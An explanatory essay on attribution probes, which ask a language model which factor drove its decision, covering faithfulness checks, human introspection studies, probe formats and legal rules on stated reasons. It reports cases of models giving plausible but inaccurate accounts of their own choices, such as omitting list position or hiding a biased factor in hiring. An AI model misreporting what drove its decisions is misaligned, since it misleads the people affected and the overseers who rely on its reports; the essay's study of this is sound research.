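# Asking a language model which factor drove its decision: top-1 and top-k attribution probes and their limits

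## What the question asks and what would make the answer true

An attribution probe is a question to a language model about which factors drove one of its decisions. Such probes are appealing mainly because the answer takes only one extra line of output and a program can read it without help. It is harder to tell whether the answer is true, partly because "drove" has several meanings and an answer can be true under one but false under another.

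*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) uses a simple probe of this kind. The prompt rates two drugs, A and B, as low, medium or high on four attributes: efficacy, safety, durability and adherence. Each drug beats the other on at least one attribute. The model has to choose the drug with the better five-year outcome for patients and then give "the single most important attribute for that choice". It must reply in one line without explanation, for example "A. Safety."

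A factor is any part of the input that an experimenter can vary separately. Here the factors are attributes; elsewhere they may be sentences or a suggestion from the user. The model must name exactly one factor in a top-1 probe, and k factors, or at most k, in a top-k probe. The format is forced choice if the model must pick from the given options and cannot answer "none", "equal" or "it depends". The drug probe is a forced-choice top-1 probe, so the model must name one attribute even if two mattered equally.

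Interpretability researchers also use the word "probe", usually for a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) to find out what information they carry. An attribution probe uses only the model's written answer, which is an example of what Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call self-explanations. They argue that a model generates such an explanation by the same process as the decision itself, with no extra information about how the decision came about, so genuine introspection is unlikely. This argument, from an opinion paper, doesn't settle how accurate the answers are, but it is a reason to check them against something other than further explanations from the same model.

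The check should establish whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what affected the decision. An explanation that convinces a human reader is called plausible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but has little to do with how the model reached its prediction. They also argue that human raters cannot assess faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

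An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they could tell from the highlights whether the model was right, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how it reached its answer. The drug probe has a milder version of this problem, because "efficacy" sounds like a good reason to choose a drug whether or not it drove the model's choice.

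### One decision and several correct answers

Suppose an experimenter has watched a model make many such choices and worked out how strongly it responds to each attribute. The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic follows the formula that Freedman and Toni fit to real choices. Each attribute has a weight, and its contribution to a decision is that weight times the number of steps by which drug A beats drug B on that attribute. A positive contribution pushes towards A and a negative one towards B.

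| Factor | Drug A | Drug B | Weight | Contribution to choosing A | Chance of A if the drugs were equal on this factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | high | low | 0.6 | +1.2 | 40% |
| Safety | high | medium | 1.0 | +1.0 | 45% |
| Durability | medium | high | 0.6 | −0.6 | 80% |
| Adherence | low | high | 0.4 | −0.8 | 83% |

The four contributions sum to +0.8. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns any sum $s$ into a probability, and for 0.8 it gives a 69% chance of choosing A. (A sum of zero gives 50%, so the example assumes that the model has no lean towards A as such.)

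Suppose the model picks A. On the most common reading, the factor that drove the choice is the one that contributed most to it, which is efficacy. This is the measured driver, identified from the model's behaviour rather than from what it says. The stated factor is the one the model names when asked. Top-1 agreement is the share of decisions in which the stated factor is the measured driver. The margin, which is the gap between the largest and second-largest contributions to the chosen option, is only 0.2 here. The measured driver also depends on which option the model picked. In the 31% of runs where the same model picks B from the same prompt, the correct answer is adherence.

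Ranking the factors by weight gives a different answer. Safety has the largest weight, so it generally matters most in this model's decisions, but the two drugs differ by only one step on safety and by two on efficacy. The answer "safety" may therefore be correct about the model's general priorities but wrong about what drove this decision.

On another, counterfactual reading, a factor is a correct answer if its absence would have changed the choice. The chance of A falls to 40% when the drugs are made equal on efficacy, and to 45% when they are made equal on safety. Either change makes B the more likely pick, so "efficacy" and "safety" are both correct, but a top-1 probe allows only one answer. Since the model still picks A fairly often after either change, the effect is better treated as a matter of degree. A factor's influence is the probability that the answer changes when an experimenter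 removes or replaces that factor and keeps the rest.

A feature can contribute to a decision even when removing it would not change the outcome. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy classifier with three features, each present or absent, worth 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The classifier outputs "yes" if the total reaches 0.5. With all three present, the total is 0.6. Removing the large feature flips the answer. Removing one small feature leaves exactly 0.5, so the answer stays "yes", although that feature contributed and would have been necessary if the other small one had been missing. No single feature is enough for a "yes", since even the largest is worth only 0.4.

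A factor passes that last test, sufficiency, if it would have produced the choice whatever the other factors had been. We can apply this to the drugs by keeping A's advantage on efficacy and either swapping or keeping the two drugs' levels on each of the other three attributes, which gives eight versions of the decision. A wins in six, ties in one and loses in one, so efficacy is mostly but not fully sufficient. Efficacy and safety together are fully sufficient, because when both favour A, it stays ahead whichever drug is better on durability and adherence. A top-2 answer can therefore state a sufficient cause here, but no top-1 answer can.

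"Necessary" has more than one technical meaning. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) define a factor's sufficiency as the probability of the outcome when the factor is present, and its necessity as the probability that the factor was present when the outcome occurred. They compare these to a classifier's precision and recall. If the drugs can also swap efficacy levels, the decision has sixteen versions. A wins seven, and efficacy favours A in six of those, so the necessity of efficacy by this definition is about 86%. This figure describes a population of decisions and doesn't establish whether this particular choice would have gone the other way.

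These distinctions matter because, on real data, the different senses often pick out different factors. Mothilal and colleagues studied classifiers that predict income or credit risk from tables of personal data, using LIME and SHAP, two common methods for scoring how much each input feature contributes. The features these methods ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. On two of the three datasets, it was easier to flip the prediction by changing features outside the top three than by changing any one of the top three. On a hospital dataset with over 200 features, LIME ranked the patient's chief complaint first, SHAP ranked demographics first, and a counterfactual method ranked triage information first. None of these classifiers were language models, and some of the disagreement comes from approximations inside each method. Still, a probe's score against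 a single such ranking will probably depend on which ranking is used.

The answer may also depend on what the listener wants explained. Following a tradition in philosophy, Watson and colleagues hold that an explanation always compares what happened (the fact) with something that might have happened instead (the foil). They suggest that a loan applicant cares less about why her credit score has its exact value than about why it fell below 700. In the drug case, somebody who wonders why the model chose A and not B will want to hear about efficacy or safety. Somebody who wonders why the model was only 69% likely to choose A should hear about adherence, which counted most against A. A clinician who takes efficacy for granted may find only safety worth mentioning. The probe's wording, "most important attribute for that choice", doesn't specify which of these questions the model should answer.

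The arithmetic above assumes that contributions add up. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, without endorsing it, and Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that it fails for language models. For example, if safety affects a model's decision only when efficacy is at least medium, neither attribute has a contribution of its own until the experimenter decides how to split their joint effect.

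### What people can report about their own choices

Psychologists ran into the same problem with people, and their best-known paper on it, Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), is pessimistic. It describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and virtually everybody denied its effect when the interviewer asked about it directly.

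Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people say why they did something, they are judging what would be a plausible cause, using theories common to their culture. They report a study by Nisbett and Bellows that tests this. Subjects read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five facts, such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The subjects rated her and then reported how each fact had affected their ratings. For ratings of intelligence, the reports correlated at 0.94 with the measured effects. For how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31, and for two other traits it was close to zero. Observers who never saw the file guessed the effects from a one-line description of each fact, and did about as well as the subjects on every rating (0.98 on intelligence).

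Nisbett and Wilson hold that an accurate report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Much the same standard applies to language models. If a model correctly names efficacy as the factor that drove its decision, but anyone would have guessed efficacy, the answer is no evidence that the model knows how it decided.

Two points weaken the case for pessimism somewhat. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions about which stimuli would matter were no better than their subjects' reports. They also concede that the stimuli they varied may often have been necessary for a response without being sufficient, so subjects "may often have been correct" in calling something else more important. Some of the apparent errors could therefore be disagreements about what "drove" means.

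Other researchers ask people how much weight they gave each factor and compare the answers with the weights that best fit their choices. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971, mostly of clinical psychologists making diagnoses and stockbrokers assessing shares, and found serious discrepancies between the two sets of weights. Nisbett and Wilson were struck instead that nearly all of these studies found some correspondence, which they attributed to professional training, because a broker can recite the rules that brokers learn.

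Recent evidence is much more favorable to self-report. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, that varied on nine attributes, and then rate how much weight they had given each one. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Decision scientists given a description of the home task had predicted a correlation of 0.44.

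Morris and colleagues also applied the outsider test. They showed each decider's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The deciders' reports still explained twice as much of the variation in fitted weights as the observers' estimates did for homes, and five times as much for films. This is evidence against the view that people only recite common theories, at least for choices of this kind.

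Morris and colleagues criticize the older studies partly for how they measured what drove people's choices. Those studies assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up, but Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did. The rest used shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone. If researchers fit the wrong kind of model to a person's choices, an accurate report can look like an error. The same risk applies when measuring what drove a language model's decision.

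I would be wrong to use these correlations to predict how attribution probes will perform. The participants knew from the start that they should attend to how they were choosing, and they rated nine weights over a whole series of choices, whereas a top-1 probe is used to get the name of one factor for one decision.

### Where a wrong answer can come from

Language models show a pattern similar to the one in the stocking study. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit, compared the free-text reasons models gave for choosing a hotel with each attribute's measured importance in their choices. The two rankings broadly agreed, with a median correlation of about 0.69 across models. But a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the measured importance and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. One model cited the hotel's brand in up to 55% of its reasons, although brand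 accounted for only 2.0% of the importance. The models were not answering a forced-choice probe, but their omission of list position is still a useful case because it has three possible causes.

A model may omit a factor that influenced its decision because the answer has to be short. A brief list of reasons may leave out a factor worth 4%. The drug probe is stricter because it allows only one factor. Even a model with perfect knowledge of its own workings would, by replying "efficacy", leave out safety, without which it would probably have chosen B. A top-1 format forces such omissions whenever more than one factor mattered.

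The form of the question is another possible cause. Asking for reasons to choose a hotel invites remarks about the hotel's qualities, which don't include its position in the list. The drug probe permits only the four attributes as answers, so if the model had picked A merely because A came first, every permitted answer would be a false attribution, meaning that it names a factor with no influence on the decision. Wording matters too, because a model asked for the "most important attribute" could give its general priority (safety) when the experimenter meant the attribute that contributed most to this choice (efficacy).

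Alternatively, the model may lack information about which factor drove its decision, and may instead name one that usually counts as a good reason. This error is easy to miss because the usual reason is often the true one. It can be detected only when the measured driver is a factor that an outsider would not have guessed.

A single answer can't separate these causes, but changing the format sometimes can. If the model names list position once it may give five factors, the earlier limit caused the omission. If it names list position once the prompt offers that as an option, the wording of the question was the cause. If the model still denies the effect, as the shoppers did when asked directly, ignorance becomes the likelier explanation, though not the only one. Nisbett and Wilson allow that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish.

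## Where language models are asked for their main factors

Researchers ask language models attribution questions in at least five forms. The examples below are invented, and all concern a model that must approve or decline the same loan application.

| Form | Instruction | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute from a list | Approve or decline, then name the one attribute that mattered most: income, existing debt, missed payments or time in job. | Decline. Existing debt. |
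| Most important words | List the three words in the applicant's letter that mattered most to your decision. | overdraft, redundancy, arrears |
| Field in structured output | Return JSON with the fields "decision" and "primary_reason". | {"decision": "decline", "primary_reason": "high debt"} |
| Closing line | End with a line that starts "Based on:" and names any document your answer depended on, or "none". | Based on: the credit report |
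| Second model as labeller | Read another model's reasoning about this application and name the factor that decided it. | existing debt |

Only the attribute list is a strict forced choice, because the closing line lets the model answer "none" and a free-text field lets it answer "no single reason". A list also makes the answers easy to score, because each permitted answer is a factor the experimenter can vary. With free text, someone has to decide whether "high debt" and "too many existing loans" are the same factor. Freedman and Toni used the attribute list for choices about public policy, software and hospital cybersecurity as well as drugs.

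Structured output gives the explanation its own field, so a program can store it next to the decision. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, gave GPT-5 the transcript of an hour-long interview with a person and had it predict that person's answers to 25 dilemmas. For each dilemma, the model returned its prediction, a short rationale, a confidence label and up to two word-for-word quotations from the transcript supporting the prediction. The quotation field works like a top-2 probe whose factors are passages of text.

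A program can check that a quotation appears in the transcript, but this doesn't establish that the passage influenced the prediction. In the same study, predictions that quoted the interviewer's follow-up questions were right somewhat more often than those that quoted only the core questions (44.5% against 39.7%), although the difference may be due to chance. The model seems to have quoted follow-ups mostly on easier dilemmas, which could explain the difference even if the follow-ups didn't help. On the dilemmas where it quoted one, guessing the most popular answer among the other participants was also about 7 percentage points more accurate.

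The structured output can also include a score for every factor, so a reader can pick out the top few. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether two database records described the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. The models returned a yes or no along with a score for how much each field or word had contributed. The prompts defined the score but deliberately left it to the model to work out the values. When asked how they had worked out the scores, different models gave largely inconsistent answers.

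A closing line suits answers that may depend on outside information, such as a retrieved document or a user's suggestion. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses a final line that starts "RELIED ON:" for this purpose.

In the last form, the question goes to a model that didn't make the decision, so it is not strictly an attribution probe. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between pairs of numbers, baby names or fictional cities. For numbers and names, a second model then read the thinking traces (the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer) and listed the factors used in the final decision, most influential first, in one to three words each. It was told to ignore statements such as "no preference" and to rely only on the trace.

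This labels the reasons written in the trace, which may differ from what drove the choice. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models tested, picked whichever name came first 82% of the time. A labeller following those instructions can report such a habit only if it appears in the trace.

### From feature charts to word lists

Explanations that list a few important words predate chat models. LIME, from 2016, removes random subsets of words from an input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a linear regression to estimate each word's effect. Its charts show the words with the largest effects. SHAP charts are similar but divide the credit differently, and one common version combines all the smaller contributions in a single bar. A top-k answer has no such bar, so its reader can't tell whether the missing factors were negligible.

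These displays probably shaped what researchers expected an explanation to look like. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, studied importance scores for words because these were by far the most popular kind of explanation in the field. They also found that ChatGPT produced short lists of phrases without being asked to explain itself. When a user asked whether a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film was positive, it said yes and cited "gorgeously elaborate," "expanded vision," and "Middle-earth."

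Huang and colleagues first asked ChatGPT to score every word in a film review from −1 to 1. They worried that this format was too unnatural to produce faithful scores, since people can't score words in such detail either, so they also tried asking for only the top k words. They intended k to be about a fifth of the number of words in the sentence. Their printed formula, $\min(1, \lfloor L/5 \rfloor)$ for a sentence of $L$ words, never gives a k above one, but their example prompts ask for three words, so they presumably meant $\max$ rather than $\min$. For a one-sentence review of a film that takes viewers "inside the rhythms of its subject", ChatGPT listed "rhythms, experience, watch".

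Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's own explanations on 100 reviews with those from LIME and from occlusion, which removes one word at a time. No method was clearly the most faithful, and the methods disagreed a good deal about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues suggest that their tests may not have been sensitive enough to separate good explanations from bad ones, so the similar results aren't strong evidence that ChatGPT's explanations were accurate.

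Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, included a standard of correctness in the question. They asked for the most important words for determining a paragraph's sentiment, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". This wording sets no limit on k and requires the words to be jointly necessary, which is easier to test than whether they are "important". They then replaced the listed words with a redaction mark and checked, in a fresh session, whether the model could still classify the paragraph. The results varied by model and task; for example, the largest Llama 2 model's word lists were faithful on two of the four tasks. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that extracts chosen by smaller models matched human judgments well but didn't always describe the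 model's decision process fully or accurately.

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of setting k. One prompt let the model list any number of keywords, and the other asked for exactly as many as human annotators had marked in the same text. Fixing the number brought the lists closer to the human ones in nearly every case. It also made the faithfulness tests fairer, because masking more words is more likely to change a prediction. Outside research datasets, though, there is usually no human annotation to supply the number.

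Many of these prompts ask about the text more than about the model's own decision. Fayyaz and colleagues gave the model a pair of sentences, such as "Two racers race on motorcycles" and "Two people are racing cars", with the label "contradiction", and asked for the keywords relevant to understanding how the sentences were related. In the faithfulness tests, the label was the model's own earlier prediction, but the model could answer well just by finding the words that clash. Madsen and colleagues likewise asked what determines a paragraph's sentiment.

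Madsen and colleagues worded some prompts in terms of what "you" or "a human" would say, and report that their findings were robust to such changes. We would expect this if the models were judging the text each time without any special knowledge of themselves, but it doesn't rule out such knowledge. Either way, these studies give only indirect evidence about probes that ask what drove a particular choice. The word-list format remains in use, and *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as common and as a simulation of feature attribution methods.

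### Tools that ask and tools that calculate

Several research tools produce similar-looking lists without asking the model anything. Inseq, an open-source library that Fayyaz and colleagues used, calculates each input word's importance from the model's attention weights or from gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if the word's internal representation changed slightly. ContextCite removes parts of the supplied context and records the effect on the answer, while MIRAGE uses the model's internals. For matching database records, Teofili and colleagues used CERTA and LEMON, which change the records and check whether the prediction changes.

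The two kinds of tool are easy to confuse because a list such as "existing debt, missed payments" looks the same whether a program calculated it or a model wrote it. Anyone who receives such a list should find out how it was produced. A calculated list can also be wrong, but its errors come from the method's assumptions rather than from the model's lack of access to its own decision process.

Teofili and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called ELLMER, which asks the model for its top k features under three different prompts and uses the answers to choose which changes to the records to test. They report explanations about as good as those from full testing, with as little as a tenth of the computation. This seems a sensible use of a top-k probe, since a falsely named factor mostly wastes a few tests. Omitting a factor that mattered may be more serious if it leads the search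 away from that factor.

These examples all come from research studies, none of which describes a commercial credit, hiring or clinical system that reports a model's own account of its main factors. The studies therefore don't show how widely companies use such probes. Adding a "primary reason" field to a prompt takes a minute and needs no special software, so many uses may be undocumented.

### Legal demands for short lists of reasons

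Some laws require organisations to give people a short list of reasons for a decision, so a top-k probe looks like a convenient way to comply. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down an applicant to state the specific "principal reasons" or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The official commentary sets no fixed number but advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, which makes the result roughly a top-4 list.

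The commentary also requires the reasons a lender gives to be factors it actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

For credit scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. The two methods can produce different lists for the same person. Each specifies a foil, the group the applicant is compared with, which the typical probe doesn't specify.

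Regulation B doesn't address whether a lender can use a language model's own account of its decision as the statement of reasons. On a plain reading, the account would meet the duty only if it reliably named the factors that had driven the decision. The lender would have to measure those factors to know whether it did, and the measurements would then be a better basis for the notice than the model's account. If the lender instead checked the probe on a sample of past decisions and relied on it for later ones, a probe that named the wrong factor in a tenth of the sample could be expected to give about a tenth of later applicants a wrong reason, and nobody would know which ones.

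The European rule is less specific. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including many that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. If such a decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful, they may ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision". The EU is still phasing in the act's rules on high-risk systems.

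Article 86 doesn't specify how many elements to give or how to identify them, so a short list might be acceptable. A model's account would still be incomplete, because the model usually has no information about what happened after it answered, such as whether a loan officer reviewed or overrode its recommendation. The organisation has to supply that information.

A model's account of a hiring decision could mislead. Madsen and colleagues recount that in 2018 Amazon found that its recruiting software counted membership of a "women's chess club" against applicants but membership of a "chess club" in their favour. If a language model with the same bias were asked for its main reason, it might well cite a lack of experience. The word "women's" is not a plausible reason to reject an engineer, so a model that answers with plausible reasons would leave it out, even though it is the factor the applicant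 most needs to know about. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that self-explanations alone are not enough when a system makes high-stakes decisions without a human, and that such systems need ongoing monitoring and stronger guarantees of reliability.

### Why people ask the model anyway

The main attraction of asking a model for its top factors is that it saves time and money. LIME's software makes 5,000 altered copies of an input by default, and with a commercial model each copy requires another paid query. Huang and colleagues cut this to an average of 183 copies per sentence, but a single explanation still took about 20 minutes. ChatGPT gave its own explanation in the same reply as its prediction.

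Asking a model to explain its decision can change the decision. In Huang and colleagues' study, ChatGPT classified 92% of reviews correctly when it gave only a prediction and a confidence score. This fell to 83% when it also had to list its top words after the prediction, and to 80% when it listed them first. The study used only 100 reviews and the prompts differed in other ways too, so some of the drop may have another cause. But Huang and colleagues point out that a model with a different prompt is effectively a different model. If a company adds a probe to a system already in use, the answers may describe decisions that the original system wouldn't have made.

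Another reason for asking is that the makers of closed models don't let outsiders see gradients or attention weights. Fayyaz and colleagues could calculate attributions for Llama and Mistral models but could only ask GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Closed access rules out only some of the alternatives, though, because methods that remove parts of the input need nothing but the model's answers. The remaining alternatives mostly just cost more than asking.

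Short answers should also be easier for a program to read, but the early word lists sometimes weren't. Fayyaz and colleagues told models to separate words with a vertical bar, but some models used commas, and the researchers had to adapt their parsing to each model. Some replies had the wrong number of words or included words that weren't in the input. A fixed list of attributes avoids most of these problems, since a program can reject any answer that isn't on the list.

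Finally, people without technical training can read the result. Herrewijnen and colleagues count this among the practical uses of self-explanations, but they warn that readers often find the explanations persuasive even when the model's prediction is wrong. They would rather have another method identify what drove the decision and have the language model put the findings into plain words, with a check that it hasn't added or dropped a cause.

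## Writing the question, and how its wording and options shape the answer

Anyone asking a model which factor most influenced its decision must choose which factors to list, whether to allow "none" as an answer, how to order the options, how to phrase the question, when to ask it and how often to repeat it. Each choice can change the factor the model names without changing its decision. Few researchers have experimented on attribution probes directly, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks such as opinion surveys and multiple-choice tests, and applying it to probes takes some inference.

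### What goes on the list

The best-known dispute about such a list concerns human voters. The exit poll for the 2004 US presidential election was in effect a top-1 attribution probe, because it asked people which one of seven issues had mattered most in deciding their vote. "Moral values" came first with 22%, ahead of the economy and jobs (20%), terrorism (19%) and Iraq (15%). Many commentators concluded that moral values had won the election for George W. Bush.

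Gary Langer and Jon Cohen, who worked on polling at ABC News, objected in *Voters and Values in the 2004 Election* (2005) that the phrase "moral values" was too vague to list beside specific issues such as taxes. After the election, the Pew Research Center tested the effect of the list by asking voters two versions of a similar question. Moral values was the choice of 27% of those who saw a list, but only 14% of those who answered in their own words mentioned moral values or anything similar, and their most common answer was Iraq.

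The exit poll's list also divided the issues unevenly. Terrorism and Iraq together drew 34%, so a list that combined them would probably have had a different winner. Splitting or combining factors can also change the measured driver of a model's decision. In the worked example, efficacy contributed +1.2 to the choice of drug A and safety contributed +1.0. If the experimenter splits efficacy into "share of patients who respond" and "size of the benefit", and each contributes +0.6, safety becomes the largest single contribution, although the model made the same choice for the same reasons. An answer is therefore right or wrong only relative to a particular list, so the probe and the behavioural measurement have to use the same one.

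Splitting a factor into two entries may make the model more likely to name it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) starts from the fact that a model that must state its choice in a single token (roughly, a word or part of one) follows a rule economists call conditional logit. Each option has a score, and its chance of selection is proportional to the exponential of that score. If four factors have equal scores, each has a 25% chance. If one of them is split into two entries that both keep the full score, each of the five entries has a 20% chance, and the two halves together get 40%. This is the simplest case, since real scores would shift somewhat when the list changed. In the study's experiments on economic choices, sensitivity to an option's position and sensitivity to the rest of the menu tended to go together. If reordering a probe's list changes the answer, adding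 a factor may therefore change it too.

Including at least one factor that should not matter is a useful check. Freedman and Toni ran two control versions of their drug task in which "packaging symmetry" or "label border thickness" replaced durability, and the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of replies. This rules out random picking from the list, but it is an easy test, since nobody would expect packaging symmetry to improve a patient's outcome. A harder decoy would be an attribute that sounds relevant but does not affect the model's choices. A factor that sounds irrelevant but may have had an effect, such as which option came first, also needs its own entry.

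### Open question or closed list

The Pew comparison doesn't show which version was right. A list may remind voters of an issue that influenced them, and an open answer may record only what came to mind first. With a language model, the experimenter can at least compare both answers with the measured driver.

Adding "other" to a closed list solves only part of the problem. After the 2008 election, Pew repeated its comparison of open and closed questions, this time listing five issues in the closed version and letting people volunteer something else. Only 8% of the people who heard the list volunteered another answer, while 43% of those asked the open question gave an answer that wasn't among the five. The economy was chosen by 58% of people given the list and named by 35% of those asked the open question.

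Language models also answer differently when they aren't given a list of options. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to three small models (12 billion parameters or fewer) as multiple choice, as agreement ratings and as open questions. One item describes a girl who finds her maths class too easy and a boy who is afraid of failing it, and asks who is bad at maths. Gemma picked "Undetermined" from the list but wrote "The boy" when the question was open, while Llama went from picking the girl to writing "Neither of them". Across all the questions, the format changed the measured bias substantially and sometimes reversed rankings. The questions were about stories and opinions rather than the models' own decisions, but there is no obvious reason why questions about a model's own decision would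 be less sensitive to format.

A sensible compromise is to first ask an open question about a small sample of decisions and use the replies to build the closed list. The experimenter then adds every factor they deliberately varied, even if the model didn't mention it. The resulting list is still easy to score and is less likely to omit the true driver. The open replies also show whether the model and the experimenter use different words for the same factors.

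### Room for "none", "equal" or "cannot tell"

A strict forced choice cannot reveal a tie. The most extensive evidence on letting models decline to choose comes from *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), which tested 24 models on 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. The researchers measured each model's stated preferences by asking it to compare two values in the abstract, and its revealed preferences by having it choose between actions in dilemmas where the values conflict. They then ranked the values by each measure and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

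When the abstract comparisons also allowed "equal preference" and "depends", the models chose one of these neutral answers in 48.2% to 100% of cases. Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers and ranked the values using only the remaining ones. This raised the ranking's correlation with the forced choices in the dilemmas, for example from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models.

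The fall is partly a product of the method, because removing the neutral answers leaves some models with too few decisive choices for a stable ranking. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't mean that their stated values are false. The rise also needs careful interpretation, because the neutral option removes the weak comparisons, which are the most likely to disagree.

Applying this to attribution probes is an inference, but the situations are similar. The model usually has to make the decision (drug A or drug B), and only the probe can offer a neutral answer. The correlation rose under that same arrangement, so allowing neutral answers in a probe should also raise top-1 agreement among the decisions for which the model names a factor. The experimenter then has to report how many decisions those are. Suppose that under a forced probe the model names the measured driver in 60 of 100 decisions,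 and that when neutral answers are allowed it names a factor in only 50 and is right in 40. Agreement rises from 60% to 80%, but the number of drivers correctly identified falls from 60 to 40.

Some neutral answers that suit a survey of values don't suit a probe. "It depends" is a reasonable answer to whether honesty matters more than privacy, but not to which factor drove a decision the model has already made. Three other options are more useful because each addresses a way the probe can mislead: "tied" covers cases where naming one factor isn't enough, "other" covers cases where the right factor isn't listed, and "cannot tell" covers cases where the model can't identify the factor. A model may still use these options badly, and "cannot tell" in particular could become a default answer, so researchers need to check how often the model chooses them when the measured driver has a large margin.

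The position of these answers in the list can also matter. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), a safety-tuned model answered questions from a social-bias benchmark that included an "unknown" option. It abstained in 92.6% of cases when "unknown" came first and in just over 95% when it came second or third. The effect on individual questions was larger than these averages suggest, as 7.8% of them switched between an answer and an abstention when only the option's position changed.

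### The case for forcing a choice

Forced choice is useful because people often endorse every item when they can. If a probe asks about each factor in turn, a model can say that all four mattered, and that answer will usually sound reasonable. Requiring the model to pick one makes it rank them.

Forcing a choice can also reduce a model's bias towards whichever answer sounds best. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models answer a personality questionnaire while playing 50 invented characters with known traits. The models answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. When they rated their agreement with statements, the second instruction moved their scores far towards the socially desirable end. When they instead had to choose which of two statements was more accurate,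 and by how much, the shift was considerably smaller, and the answers still largely reflected the characters' traits.

Two features of that questionnaire limit what it implies for probes. Models answered on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate", and the midpoint presumably let them answer "equal", so the choice was not strictly forced. More importantly, Okada and colleagues paired statements that were almost equally desirable, with a gap of at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale. The factors in a real decision aren't matched for desirability. If the list contains "patient safety" and "appeared first in the prompt", forcing a choice doesn't stop a model from picking the more respectable one.

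Okada and colleagues also point out that in a forced choice, one option can gain only if another loses, so counts of how often a respondent picks each option add up to a constant. These counts don't show whether a model that names safety in 40% of its decisions has strong priorities or is close to indifferent among all four attributes.

Changing the answer format sometimes makes little difference. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, Saim and Jiang (2026) had models play 50 fictional characters and choose one of three ways to handle an emotional situation, such as hiding a feeling or expressing it openly. When they repeated the test with a separate rating for each option, the correlations between personality and preferred strategy broadly kept the same direction. This suggests that patterns across 50 characters and 500 scenarios hold up when the format changes. It is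 weaker evidence that any single answer would stay the same, which matters because a top-1 probe is often meant to explain a single decision.

Studies disagree about how question format affects models' answers. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test of cultural values, reviews this work. Some studies found that models' survey answers drift towards random choice after correction for order and label effects, others that cultural effects become stronger once models can answer freely, and others that multiple-choice and open answers are fairly consistent. These studies examined opinions and values, so they can't show which format gives the most accurate attribution.

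None of these studies changes only the format of an attribution probe while keeping the decisions the same. Freedman and Toni come closest. Besides asking for the single most important attribute, they had the same model score all four attributes from 0 to 1 on the same problems. The two methods identified the attribute that best explained the model's choices about equally often (61.0% and 61.3%). But the model named the most important attribute in the same reply as its choice, and scored the attributes in a fresh context where it wasn't asked to choose, so the format and the context changed together. Their effects could have cancelled out, leaving the totals nearly equal. It would be easy to test format alone by saving a set of decisions and asking the model about them in each format.

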